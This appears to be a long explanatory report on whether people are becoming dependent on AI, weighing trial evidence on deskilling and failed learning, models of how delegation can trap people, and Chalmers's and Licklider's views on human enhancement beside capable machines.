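# Human dependence on AI, and whether enhanced humans could close the capability gap

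## The two questions and the terms needed to judge them

People are handing artificial intelligence (AI) systems a growing share of the mental work they used to do themselves, including writing, calculating, programming and planning. This raises two questions. Will people come to depend on AI so much that they can no longer manage without it? And if science found ways to raise human mental ability, through genetic changes, brain implants or computer copies of brains, would AI still be able to do more than humans?

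The answers to the two questions affect each other. Someone who relies on a tool only slightly better than their own effort loses little by giving it up. If the tool is far better and remains so, giving it up means losing results that nobody can get any other way, so dependence matters more the longer the gap lasts. The usual proposal for escaping dependence is to enhance humans, because more capable people would need AI less, or could at least check and direct it. Both questions came up in the replies to Colbourn's *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (2023), a forum thread on how advanced AI might turn out well. Matthew Barnett expected humans to retire while AI ran the world, and Andy McKenzie asked whether emulated brains might keep up.

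Judging either question requires knowing what AI can do now, which is much more than the chatbots of 2023 could do. As of December 2026, AI systems operate computers in addition to answering questions. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, draft summaries of its own research, analyse scientific data, and install and test software. *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model of that name as Anthropic's most capable for technical work, with strengths in coding, finance and the sciences. The change in mathematics has been abrupt. According to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, in May AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, in September OpenAI released a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and in October it released hundreds of solutions to other open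 questions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on that proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental work there is.

### Reliance, dependence and enhancement

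Reliance means using AI for a task one could still do without it. Dependence means that losing the AI would leave a person or institution unable to do what it needs to do, or able to do it only with great difficulty or expense. The two look the same from outside while the AI works, and frequency of use is poor evidence for telling them apart. A manager who uses AI every hour for chores may lose only some time without it, while a hospital that consults a system once a week may depend on it completely because nobody on the staff can make that decision any longer.

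People usually become dependent on AI through cognitive offloading, which means having something outside the head do part of one's remembering, reasoning or deciding. Offloading can go on for a lifetime without harm, as it does with shopping lists, but it can also lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A student who has used AI from the start may never acquire the skill, which is different from deskilling because the student would have to learn it rather than recover it. For whole societies, the worry is called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence in small steps, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them influence. A society can depend on something without being disempowered, as a town depends on its waterworks but still governs them.

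Enhancement here means a lasting change to a person that raises mental capability above what that person would otherwise have. Using an outside tool does not count. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) uses the term more broadly. He includes genetics, drugs, surgery, education and implants, but also the "extended mind", a brain that does more because it sits in an ever more sophisticated environment. By that definition, anyone with a good AI assistant is already enhanced, and the enhancement might be the very thing they depend on. It would then make little sense to ask whether enhancement could free people from dependence on AI, so this report uses the narrower definition.

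### Which human, and which gap

The capability gap is the difference between what the best AI systems can do and what humans can do, so it depends on which humans are being compared. An unaided person works without AI, while an assisted person can use it. A biologically enhanced person has a living brain with lasting improvements from genes, drugs, surgery or an implant. An emulated person is a whole brain emulation (also called an upload), which is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would.

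Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both, can be either assistance or enhancement. An implant that lastingly improved its owner's memory would be an enhancement. An implant that only sped up communication with an AI system would create a hybrid, a person and an AI system working as one unit. That person would lose the gain if the connection ended, so for judging dependence they count as assisted, even if the device is deep in the brain.

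The gap can also be measured by absolute ability, speed or cost, and these can give different results for the same pair. Absolute ability is what each side can achieve given ample time and money. Speed is how long the result takes, and cost is how much money it takes. OpenAI reports ability and speed together for operating a computer. On the OSWorld 2.0 test, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. An enhanced human who matched an AI's score could still be too slow or too expensive to employ.

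The extent to which speed and ability are separate is debatable. In 2010, Chalmers assumed that they are independent, so running a mind faster does not by itself make it more intelligent. In his later response to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, or about 158 million seconds. He placed this being many levels above us, even though it might never have an idea that a human physicist could not have. He granted that the boundary is hard to draw and suggested separating gains in speed from gains in the underlying method. In practice, a large enough difference in speed is a difference in what one can do, because most problems have a deadline.

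There remains the question whether a human adds anything to a team that includes AI. Comparing an assisted person with AI on absolute ability is close to useless, because the person can always copy out the AI's answer and draw level. The informative figure is the team's result minus the result of the AI alone. Write H for what a person achieves unaided, A for the AI alone and T for the two together, all on one scale. Then

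T − H = (A − H) + (T − A).

The left side is what the person would lose if the AI went away. The right side is the gap between the AI and the unaided person, plus the person's own contribution to the team. In a made-up example where H is 40, A is 70 and T is 75, the person contributes 5 and would lose 35 without the AI.

That loss amounts to dependence only if the person needs to achieve more than H. If 30 is enough, it is reliance, and if the job requires 50, it is dependence. Deskilling can turn reliance into dependence by lowering H, and competition can do so by raising what the job requires once everyone else is using AI. Enhancement raises H, so an enhanced person who reached 60 would no longer be dependent, at least until the job required more than 60. Because job requirements can rise, a lasting gap matters even to people who have kept all their skills.

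### One problem, several pairs

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much depends on the choice of pair. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from the estimate given by a known formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day two bodies that look after Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

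The capability gap looks enormous if the comparison is with unaided humans. The Riemann Hypothesis had been open for 167 years. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a separate attempt by the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo is 940 pages long and, by his own account, far from ready. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the successful proof runs from 6 October to 16 November.

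But the other side of that comparison was a team that included Alpöge. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge was already trying to combine two ideas that appear in a simplified "toy" setting, and steered the search to a real setting that resembled it. From then on, Claude supplied one surprising step after another and "far outpaced me near the finish line". So the expert seems to have added direction early and rather little later. The computer check covers the proof, but the main evidence for who contributed what is Alpöge's word. Measuring the value of Alpöge's direction would require running the same system without it.

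Jarred Sumner, a software developer at Anthropic, is a layman in mathematics who left high school at 16 and has no formal training in the advanced parts of the subject. In August, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sumner put the problem to an unreleased Claude model, which tried 650 ideas in a row without success. Sumner then typed three everyday English words. Claude directed about 60 subordinate AI agents in a much broader search and in a day and a half had a proof that raised progress on the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The percentage is presumably the share of the relevant points, the "zeros", proved to lie on the line where Riemann placed all of them. In absolute ability, Sumner with Claude had passed every unaided mathematician in history on this partial result. Sumner contributed no mathematics, and a simple program could have supplied the three words.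 There is no comparable result from a biologically enhanced or emulated mathematician, only argument about what one might do.

De Toffoli and Duede would reject the whole comparison. They argue that a proof must be something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight, and that 17 million lines of code do not qualify. Their objection changes the task but does not dispute the result. AI has established whether the hypothesis is true, but most of the work of making humans understand why remained to be done when Alpöge published, although Anthropic researchers later cut the code to about 76,000 lines. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the mathematician Jack Thorne, which was the occasion for Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Humans are indispensable to human understanding more or less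 by definition, which is a reason to be careful about citing their role in it to show that they can keep up with AI.

### Places for humans beside more capable machines

AI could become far more capable than unaided humans in every area. Chalmers uses "superintelligence" for AI that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He sees four possibilities for humans in a world with AI well above the human level: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

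Chalmers dismisses extinction as obviously undesirable. In isolation, humans carry on with little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps with one group inside a virtual world. He compares this to a society that chooses not to see progress elsewhere. In inferiority, humans share a world with the AI systems as lesser beings. He doubts this would work, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do, and he fears our lives would lose their significance. Inferiority would be more attractive if the AI systems valued human happiness most, but he would still much rather be their peer. That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by emulating them and then enhancing the emulation.

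Biological tissue is limited in speed, and the brain's architecture may also limit thought, so Chalmers expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage". To match machines in the long run, he writes, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely", by replacing the brain part by part or by scanning it into a computer. He considers whether the person would survive this to be among the hardest questions in philosophy.

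Chalmers's preference for integration rests partly on how he defines the alternatives. His category of inferiority includes both people who are less capable than their machines but still direct them and people who have lost all say, and the case against the first situation is much weaker. Different people could also end up in different situations. The timing of AI progress has also weakened his case. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he thought enhancement might itself lead to greater-than-human intelligence. In mathematics, AI got there first, so enhanced humans would now have to catch up.

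Half a century before Chalmers, the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership between humans and computers that needed no change to the brain. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared it to the partnership between the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a certain insect, and that insect, which cannot eat without the tree. Mutual dependence was therefore part of the idea from the start. Humans would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think.

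Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he called the partnership a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much military thinking by themselves, which left perhaps five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", a range so wide that the prediction could hardly be proved wrong. The Riemann proof fits his division of labour at the beginning, when Alpöge chose the direction, but not near the end, when the ideas came from Claude.

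Judging whether that interim is closing, and whether enhancement could prolong it, requires answering several other questions first. The first is how to recognise dependence in a single person, because claims about its reversal or spread mean little without a test for it. The next are whether dependence can be reversed and how it works in a whole society, where no individual's decision to stop may be enough. What a person still adds to AI then determines how much enhancement has to build on. The remaining questions are how much living brains could gain, what the prospects are for emulated ones, and whether humans and AI systems would remain distinct, since there would be no gap between them if they merged. Those answers are needed to judge whether the gap would outlast enhancement.

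## How to tell whether a person has come to depend on AI

The most direct way to find out whether someone depends on AI is to take it away and see whether they can still do what they need to do. To find out whether AI made them dependent, researchers also need a comparison. They let one group use AI for a while, give another group the same work without it, and then test everyone unaided. If they assign people to the groups at random, the groups start out alike on average, so a difference in the unaided test is probably an effect of having had AI. The experiment measures how much AI use raised or lowered H, which again stands for what a person achieves unaided.

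A fall in H means dependence only if it leaves the person with less H than they need. Nearly all the experiments so far have measured H but not how much of it people need, so they can show that someone has moved towards dependence but rarely that they have reached it.

AI use could cause that movement in four ways. People might make less effort when they work alone. They might misjudge what they can do alone, and so not notice a problem until the AI is gone. Experienced people might lose skills, and learners might never acquire them. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal among these effects.

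### Why easier measures mislead

Performance with AI is a poor guide to H, because the two can move in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Students who could consult GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

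People's own accounts of their AI use are not much more reliable. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, some with AI and some without. The students with AI scored higher on a test afterwards, yet the two groups rated their own knowledge about equally. Of the students with AI, 17% said it had drafted text for them, but the chat logs showed that it had done so for 29%.

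Correlations between AI use and skill have a different weakness, because people choose how much AI to use. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for people who had not asked. Some of that gap may have existed beforehand, since people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help.

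Selection can also hide harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of heavy AI use in someone's practice record were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. Qualifying for those contests takes skill, so people who had let AI do their practice would mostly have failed to qualify.

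Even a randomised experiment fails if people keep using AI after the researchers tell them to stop. This happened when Shen and Tamkin (2026) piloted a trial with programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. On one online platform, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, two proctors per room watched the undergraduates.

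### Lower effort

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, so people had the AI for roughly ten minutes.

The first trial used fractions, starting with problems like 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to three-step calculations. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for twelve problems. The researchers had supplied it with the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

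Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that trial. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left the groups unequal in ability and probably inflated the result. In a larger repeat, they tested everyone on easy fractions before giving anyone AI, and based the exclusions on that test. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case the disappearance itself was distracting. The third trial replaced fractions with reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

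| Trial | People analysed | Problems solved unaided (after AI / never had AI) | Problems skipped (after AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The fall in unaided performance appears in all three trials, though fixing the flaw reduced it from 17 percentage points to 6 in the fractions task. The evidence that people give up more often is weaker, because the difference in the improved fractions trial was small enough that it could be due to chance.

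Ten minutes is too short for an adult to forget fractions. More likely, the comparison group had warmed up on the earlier problems while many people with AI had not, and the AI group had become less willing to struggle. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. Payment may also have mattered, because participants earned the same whether or not they solved anything. Someone sitting a real exam might have persisted. The trials establish a causal effect within minutes of losing the AI, but nobody tested the participants an hour or a day later.

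A widely cited survey of mental effort is weak evidence that people depend on AI. Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported making less mental effort when they used AI. Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys are observational and may not capture causes. People also use tools to save effort, and a survey of effort during AI use cannot show what the same people would do without it.

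In the other study, Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through the scalp while people wrote essays. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites the study's main result, that ChatGPT users had the lowest neural engagement. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies limited by small samples. Even in a large sample, lower brain activity would be unsurprising when software does most of the task, and would not by itself indicate lasting change.

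### Misplaced confidence

AI could make people overconfident, because someone who has just produced good work with it may credit their own ability. Fan cites a commentary in which Yan and colleagues warn of a "performance illusion", where people mistake assisted results for learning. Fan also describes a trial by a different Fan and colleagues, with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT raised essay scores without any detectable gain in knowledge. The participants with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness".

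People can monitor themselves less without overrating their ability, however, and researchers who asked directly have found little evidence that AI users overrate themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers with AI learned less than the others and also rated their own learning lower. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the students with AI knew more than the others but did not rate themselves any higher. When asked how much AI had changed their test scores, those students came close to the measured effect, whereas the students who had worked without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. Misplaced confidence, at least in one's own unaided skill, has the weakest causal support of the four effects.

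### Deskilling among experienced doctors

Deskilling is hard to study by experiment, because researchers need people who already have a skill and enough time for them to lose it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

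*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and after they introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. Once introduced, the system was on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors still did part of their work unaided. The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

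The study compared two periods, and AI was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients also differed somewhat in age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this and still found the fall, but Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, as would happen if those high rates were partly luck. The data also lacked withdrawal time, the time doctors spend looking as they draw the instrument out, so they can't show whether busier doctors were hurrying.

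Another of the paper's figures is hard to explain by deskilling alone. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Pooled randomised trials had suggested that AI would raise the rate by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that those trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already lost some of their unaided skill. A change in patients or workload would explain the figure equally well, since it would lower detection rates both with and without AI.

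Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no deskilling among 13 doctors in Norway, who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they gave it up, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for the patients they saw, their rate after giving up AI was no real improvement on their rate before it, so they had not learned from the AI either.

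Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests a reason their results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the Polish fall may have had little to do with AI. The Norwegian count also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show a decline limited to those smaller polyps.

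Neither team assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so there is no causal evidence yet that AI deskills experts. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) seems right to class the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

In colonoscopy, at least, we can measure how much skill doctors need as well as how much they have. Zhou notes that American doctors now have a target detection rate of 35%, while Poland sets no target. By the American standard, the Polish doctors' detection rates were too low both before AI was introduced and when they used it. This shortfall is a problem with the quality of care rather than dependence on AI.

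### Skills that learners never acquire

Learners are easier to study than experts, since an hour is long enough to begin learning something. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half were given an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellows programme hosted the research, reports average scores of 50% for the programmers given the assistant and 67% for the others. The gap given in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

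The AI group gained very little in return for this loss. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The widest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that the programmers without AI ran into and had to fix themselves. Missing out on this skill is unfortunate because people who hand coding to AI still need it to check what they get back.

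The quiz came right after the task, so it could not show whether the gap lasted. Two trials in Fan's review tested people later. Barcaui had 120 undergraduates study either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower. Failure to learn is therefore the effect with the best causal evidence, which includes the exam result from the Turkish schools and covers periods from under an hour to about a semester.

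Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result in a careful experiment. Their students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, whose average was 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference was just short of statistical significance. Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, but a smaller gain remained when the researchers excluded rule-breakers. Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student past another 7 or 8% of the class. However, many of those studies tested specially designed teaching tools rather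 than ordinary chatbots.

Time probably explains part of why AI helped these students and harmed the programmers. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could, which rewards copying. Contractor and Reyes gave all the students the same period, and those with AI spent as long on the work as those without it, but spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. The tests also differed. The students had to know about a subject, which a good explanation can teach, while the programmers had to understand and repair code, which takes practice.

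Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the drafts.

### Guidance instead of answers

If the harm comes from AI doing the work, a tool that makes the user do it should cause less. In the Turkish trial, some students used such a tool, the same GPT-4 model with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions. Their practice results rose by 127%, far more than with the ordinary chatbot, and on the unaided exam they did about as well as students who had never had AI. Fan notes that a deficit too small to detect remains possible. In a second trial, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 participants practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed and coached them, and they improved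 by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect.

But withholding answers can go too far. Alsaiari and colleagues randomly assigned 329 students to different kinds of AI feedback for a semester. When the feedback only prompted students to reflect, 12.1% revised their work, compared with 27.5% when it also gave specific directions. Beginners often didn't know what to do with a question. Because the trial compared kinds of AI feedback, it is better evidence about how to design an AI tutor than about whether to use one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which draws people's attention to their own thinking, reduces how much they offload to AI assistants.

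People can also get guidance from an ordinary chatbot by asking for it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, four programmers who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar split in their improved fractions trial. Of the participants with AI, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI.

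These people chose their own way of using AI, and the more able or curious ones may have chosen better, so their results don't show that AI is harmless to anyone who uses it well. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, the 37 people who had access to the AI but said they had ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. AI they never used is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably better or more determined to begin with, even though the pretest had found no significant differences. The Turkish trial, which assigned people their tools, is good evidence that the choice of tool matters, but so far nobody has managed to assign people a way of thinking while they use one.

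### The missing years

Worries about dependence are mostly about the effects of years of daily use, and no randomised trial has lasted nearly that long. The longest-term evidence so far comes from *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ten years of school and college mathematics records from ALEKS, an online learning platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that the student has to manipulate on screen. After ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems, by 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% among high-school students, and there was none among ten-year-olds. The fall did not appear in supervised tests, which suggests that students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

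Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at what students remembered. On supervised test questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. If 70% of students would once have answered a question correctly, about 64% would after the drop. The margin of error runs from 57% to just under 70%, so the true loss could be large or trivial. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain except by students using AI.

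This is good evidence that something changed across a population, but weaker evidence about any one person. The researchers could not see who used AI. The study times and test results come from separate datasets, so nobody has shown that the students who rushed were the ones who forgot. Fan thinks the whole field has this gap. AI companies have millions of conversations but don't know what their users can do unaided, while experimenters measure unaided ability in at most about a thousand people at a time. So Fan claims only that existing data are not enough to determine whether AI is eroding skills across society.

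AI researchers have hardly studied whether relying on AI erodes people's skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling. Most of the research comes from education, medicine and psychology, where a new generation of AI can arrive before a trial has been run and published.

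The technology in these experiments is already old. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's used GPT-4o, a chatbot that responds only when prompted. Some of the programmers spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask, and Shen and Tamkin think this effort may have taught them something. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which can carry out a whole task from one instruction. Fan proposes following consenting users over time, varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback, and regularly testing them without the AI.

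## How to tell whether dependence can still be reversed

Dependence is reversible if a person or institution could go back to managing without AI, with the resources they can spare and before the interruption does serious harm. Time matters as much as skill. A surgeon might regain a technique with three months of practice, but that won't help the patients booked for next week. People also have to want to go back, and continued use of AI can make that choice less and less reasonable.

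### How delegation feeds itself

Someone hands a task to AI to save effort. They then practise less, and their unaided skill falls. The next time, doing the task themselves would take longer or turn out worse, so delegating looks more worthwhile than before, even though the AI has not improved.

In an invented example of this loop, Maria writes a monthly report that takes her 10 hours unaided and 2 hours with AI. Her skill shrinks by 5% each month she doesn't use it, so after a year it is at 0.95¹², or about 54%, of its original level. With half her original skill, she would need twice the time, and relearning would take an hour for each percentage point lost.

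| Months without practice | Skill left | Hours per report unaided | Hours saved by using AI | Hours to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 54% | 18.5 | 16.5 | 46 |
| 24 | 29% | 34 | 32 | 71 |

After a year, AI saves Maria about twice as much time as it did at the start. To go back to working without it, she would have to spend 46 hours relearning the skill and then give up 8 hours every month. Her only gain would be protection against losing the AI. Even if she lost it once a year and relearned the skill each time, the relearning would take less than 4 hours a month on average. She could foresee all of this and still reasonably choose never to go back.

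The answer might change if Maria's work couldn't wait for a week of relearning, or if she enjoyed writing the reports. It also depends on how fast skill fades. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) estimates a loss of about 2% a week in colonoscopy but only 0.2% a month among airline pilots. At the pilots' rate, Maria would still have about 98% of her skill after a year. Each estimate rests on a single reported decline, and the colonoscopy figure comes from the Polish study, where changes in patients or workload may explain the decline.

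*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, also points out that each act of delegation can be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. It describes deskilling as simple to treat in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. Maria, however, has no good reason to resume that practice.

### When the loop becomes a trap

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn the loop into two equations. Let H be a person's unaided skill and A the AI's skill, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let D be the share of tasks the person delegates. Then

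dH/dt = H(1 − H)[(1 − D)(1 − H) − cDH]

dD/dt = kD(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, the tasks people still do themselves raise their skill, and the tasks they delegate lower it at a rate set by c. In the second, the squared terms measure how far people's work and the AI's work fall short of perfect, so people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. The constant k sets how quickly they adjust.

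The model has two stable states. Depending on where they start, people end up either doing everything themselves with full skill or delegating everything with none. If c is 2 and the AI's skill is 0.5, a person as skilled as the AI eventually becomes dependent if they delegate more than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.9, the threshold for a person who matches it is just over 5%, and it is the same or lower for less skilled people. As the AI approaches perfection, the range of starting points from which people avoid dependence shrinks to nothing.

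The trap arises because people adjust how much they delegate according to results. Someone who delegates half their tasks regardless of results settles at a skill of one third, again with c at 2. If they cut the share to a fifth, their skill climbs back to two thirds. A fixed rule about what to do unaided therefore keeps dependence reversible in this model, even when AI does the work better. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the equations to data on real people, and the extreme outcomes come partly from the model's simplifications. When they changed the model so that people could learn from the AI's work, heavy delegators kept some skill.

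Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model general intelligence rather than skill at a task. Their variables are X for reasoning about new problems, Y for accumulated knowledge and Z for AI capability:

dX/dt = m₁ + p₁X + q₁Y

dY/dt = m₂ + p₂Y + q₂X

ε dZ/dt = Z(1 − Z/Z_max)

The constants m₁ and m₂ are steady inputs. The p terms are negative because each ability fades on its own, and the q terms are positive because each ability supports the other. Because ε is small, AI changes much faster than people do, until AI reaches its ceiling, Z_max. AI alters each p and q by w × R⁴/(R⁴ + 1), where R is AI capability relative to human ability and w is the effect at full strength, which can be helpful or harmful.

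Without AI, reasoning settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105 on an IQ-type scale, and both return to those levels after a disturbance. AI raises both if it strengthens the links between them. But AI might weaken q₂, the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, if people stopped thinking through what they learn. If this harmful effect at full strength is more than about 1.23 times q₂, and nothing else changes, rising AI capability can eventually remove the stable state, leaving no positive level at which knowledge can settle.

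That is a demanding condition, and there is no evidence that AI meets it. Jolakoski and colleagues tried a range of AI effects but didn't estimate them from data. Their model also has no variable for delegation, so it can't be used to predict when delegating too much would push a particular user past the tipping point. The choice of general intelligence is also doubtful. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, cites researchers who think that offloading may harm specific skills but warn against inferring a broad decline in basic mental ability. Huang and Vishnoi's model is more useful for deciding whether to delegate a task.

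Park and colleagues' model resembles Huang and Vishnoi's, but adds social pressure to delegate and makes relearning slow for people with little skill left. In their simulations, human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert level, a threshold they call a hypothesis. By their benchmarks, GPT-4 had reached it by March 2023. With AI at 90% of expert level, human capability settled at 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making everyone work without AI one day in five, the rule Park and colleagues favour, raised it to only 0.31, while two days in five raised it to 0.53.

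They also say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. That is hard to believe for any skill that someone can still teach. The estimate follows largely from their assumption that people learn in proportion to the skill they already have, with only a small allowance for education. When they raised that allowance from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery took 28 time steps instead of 78. So whether anyone is left to teach may matter more than how much any one person has forgotten.

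### The irony of automation

People who delegate a task often remain responsible for the result, so they need enough skill to judge it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then expect the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. By then the operator is out of practice, and taking over requires more skill than usual because something has gone wrong with the process. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, therefore "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

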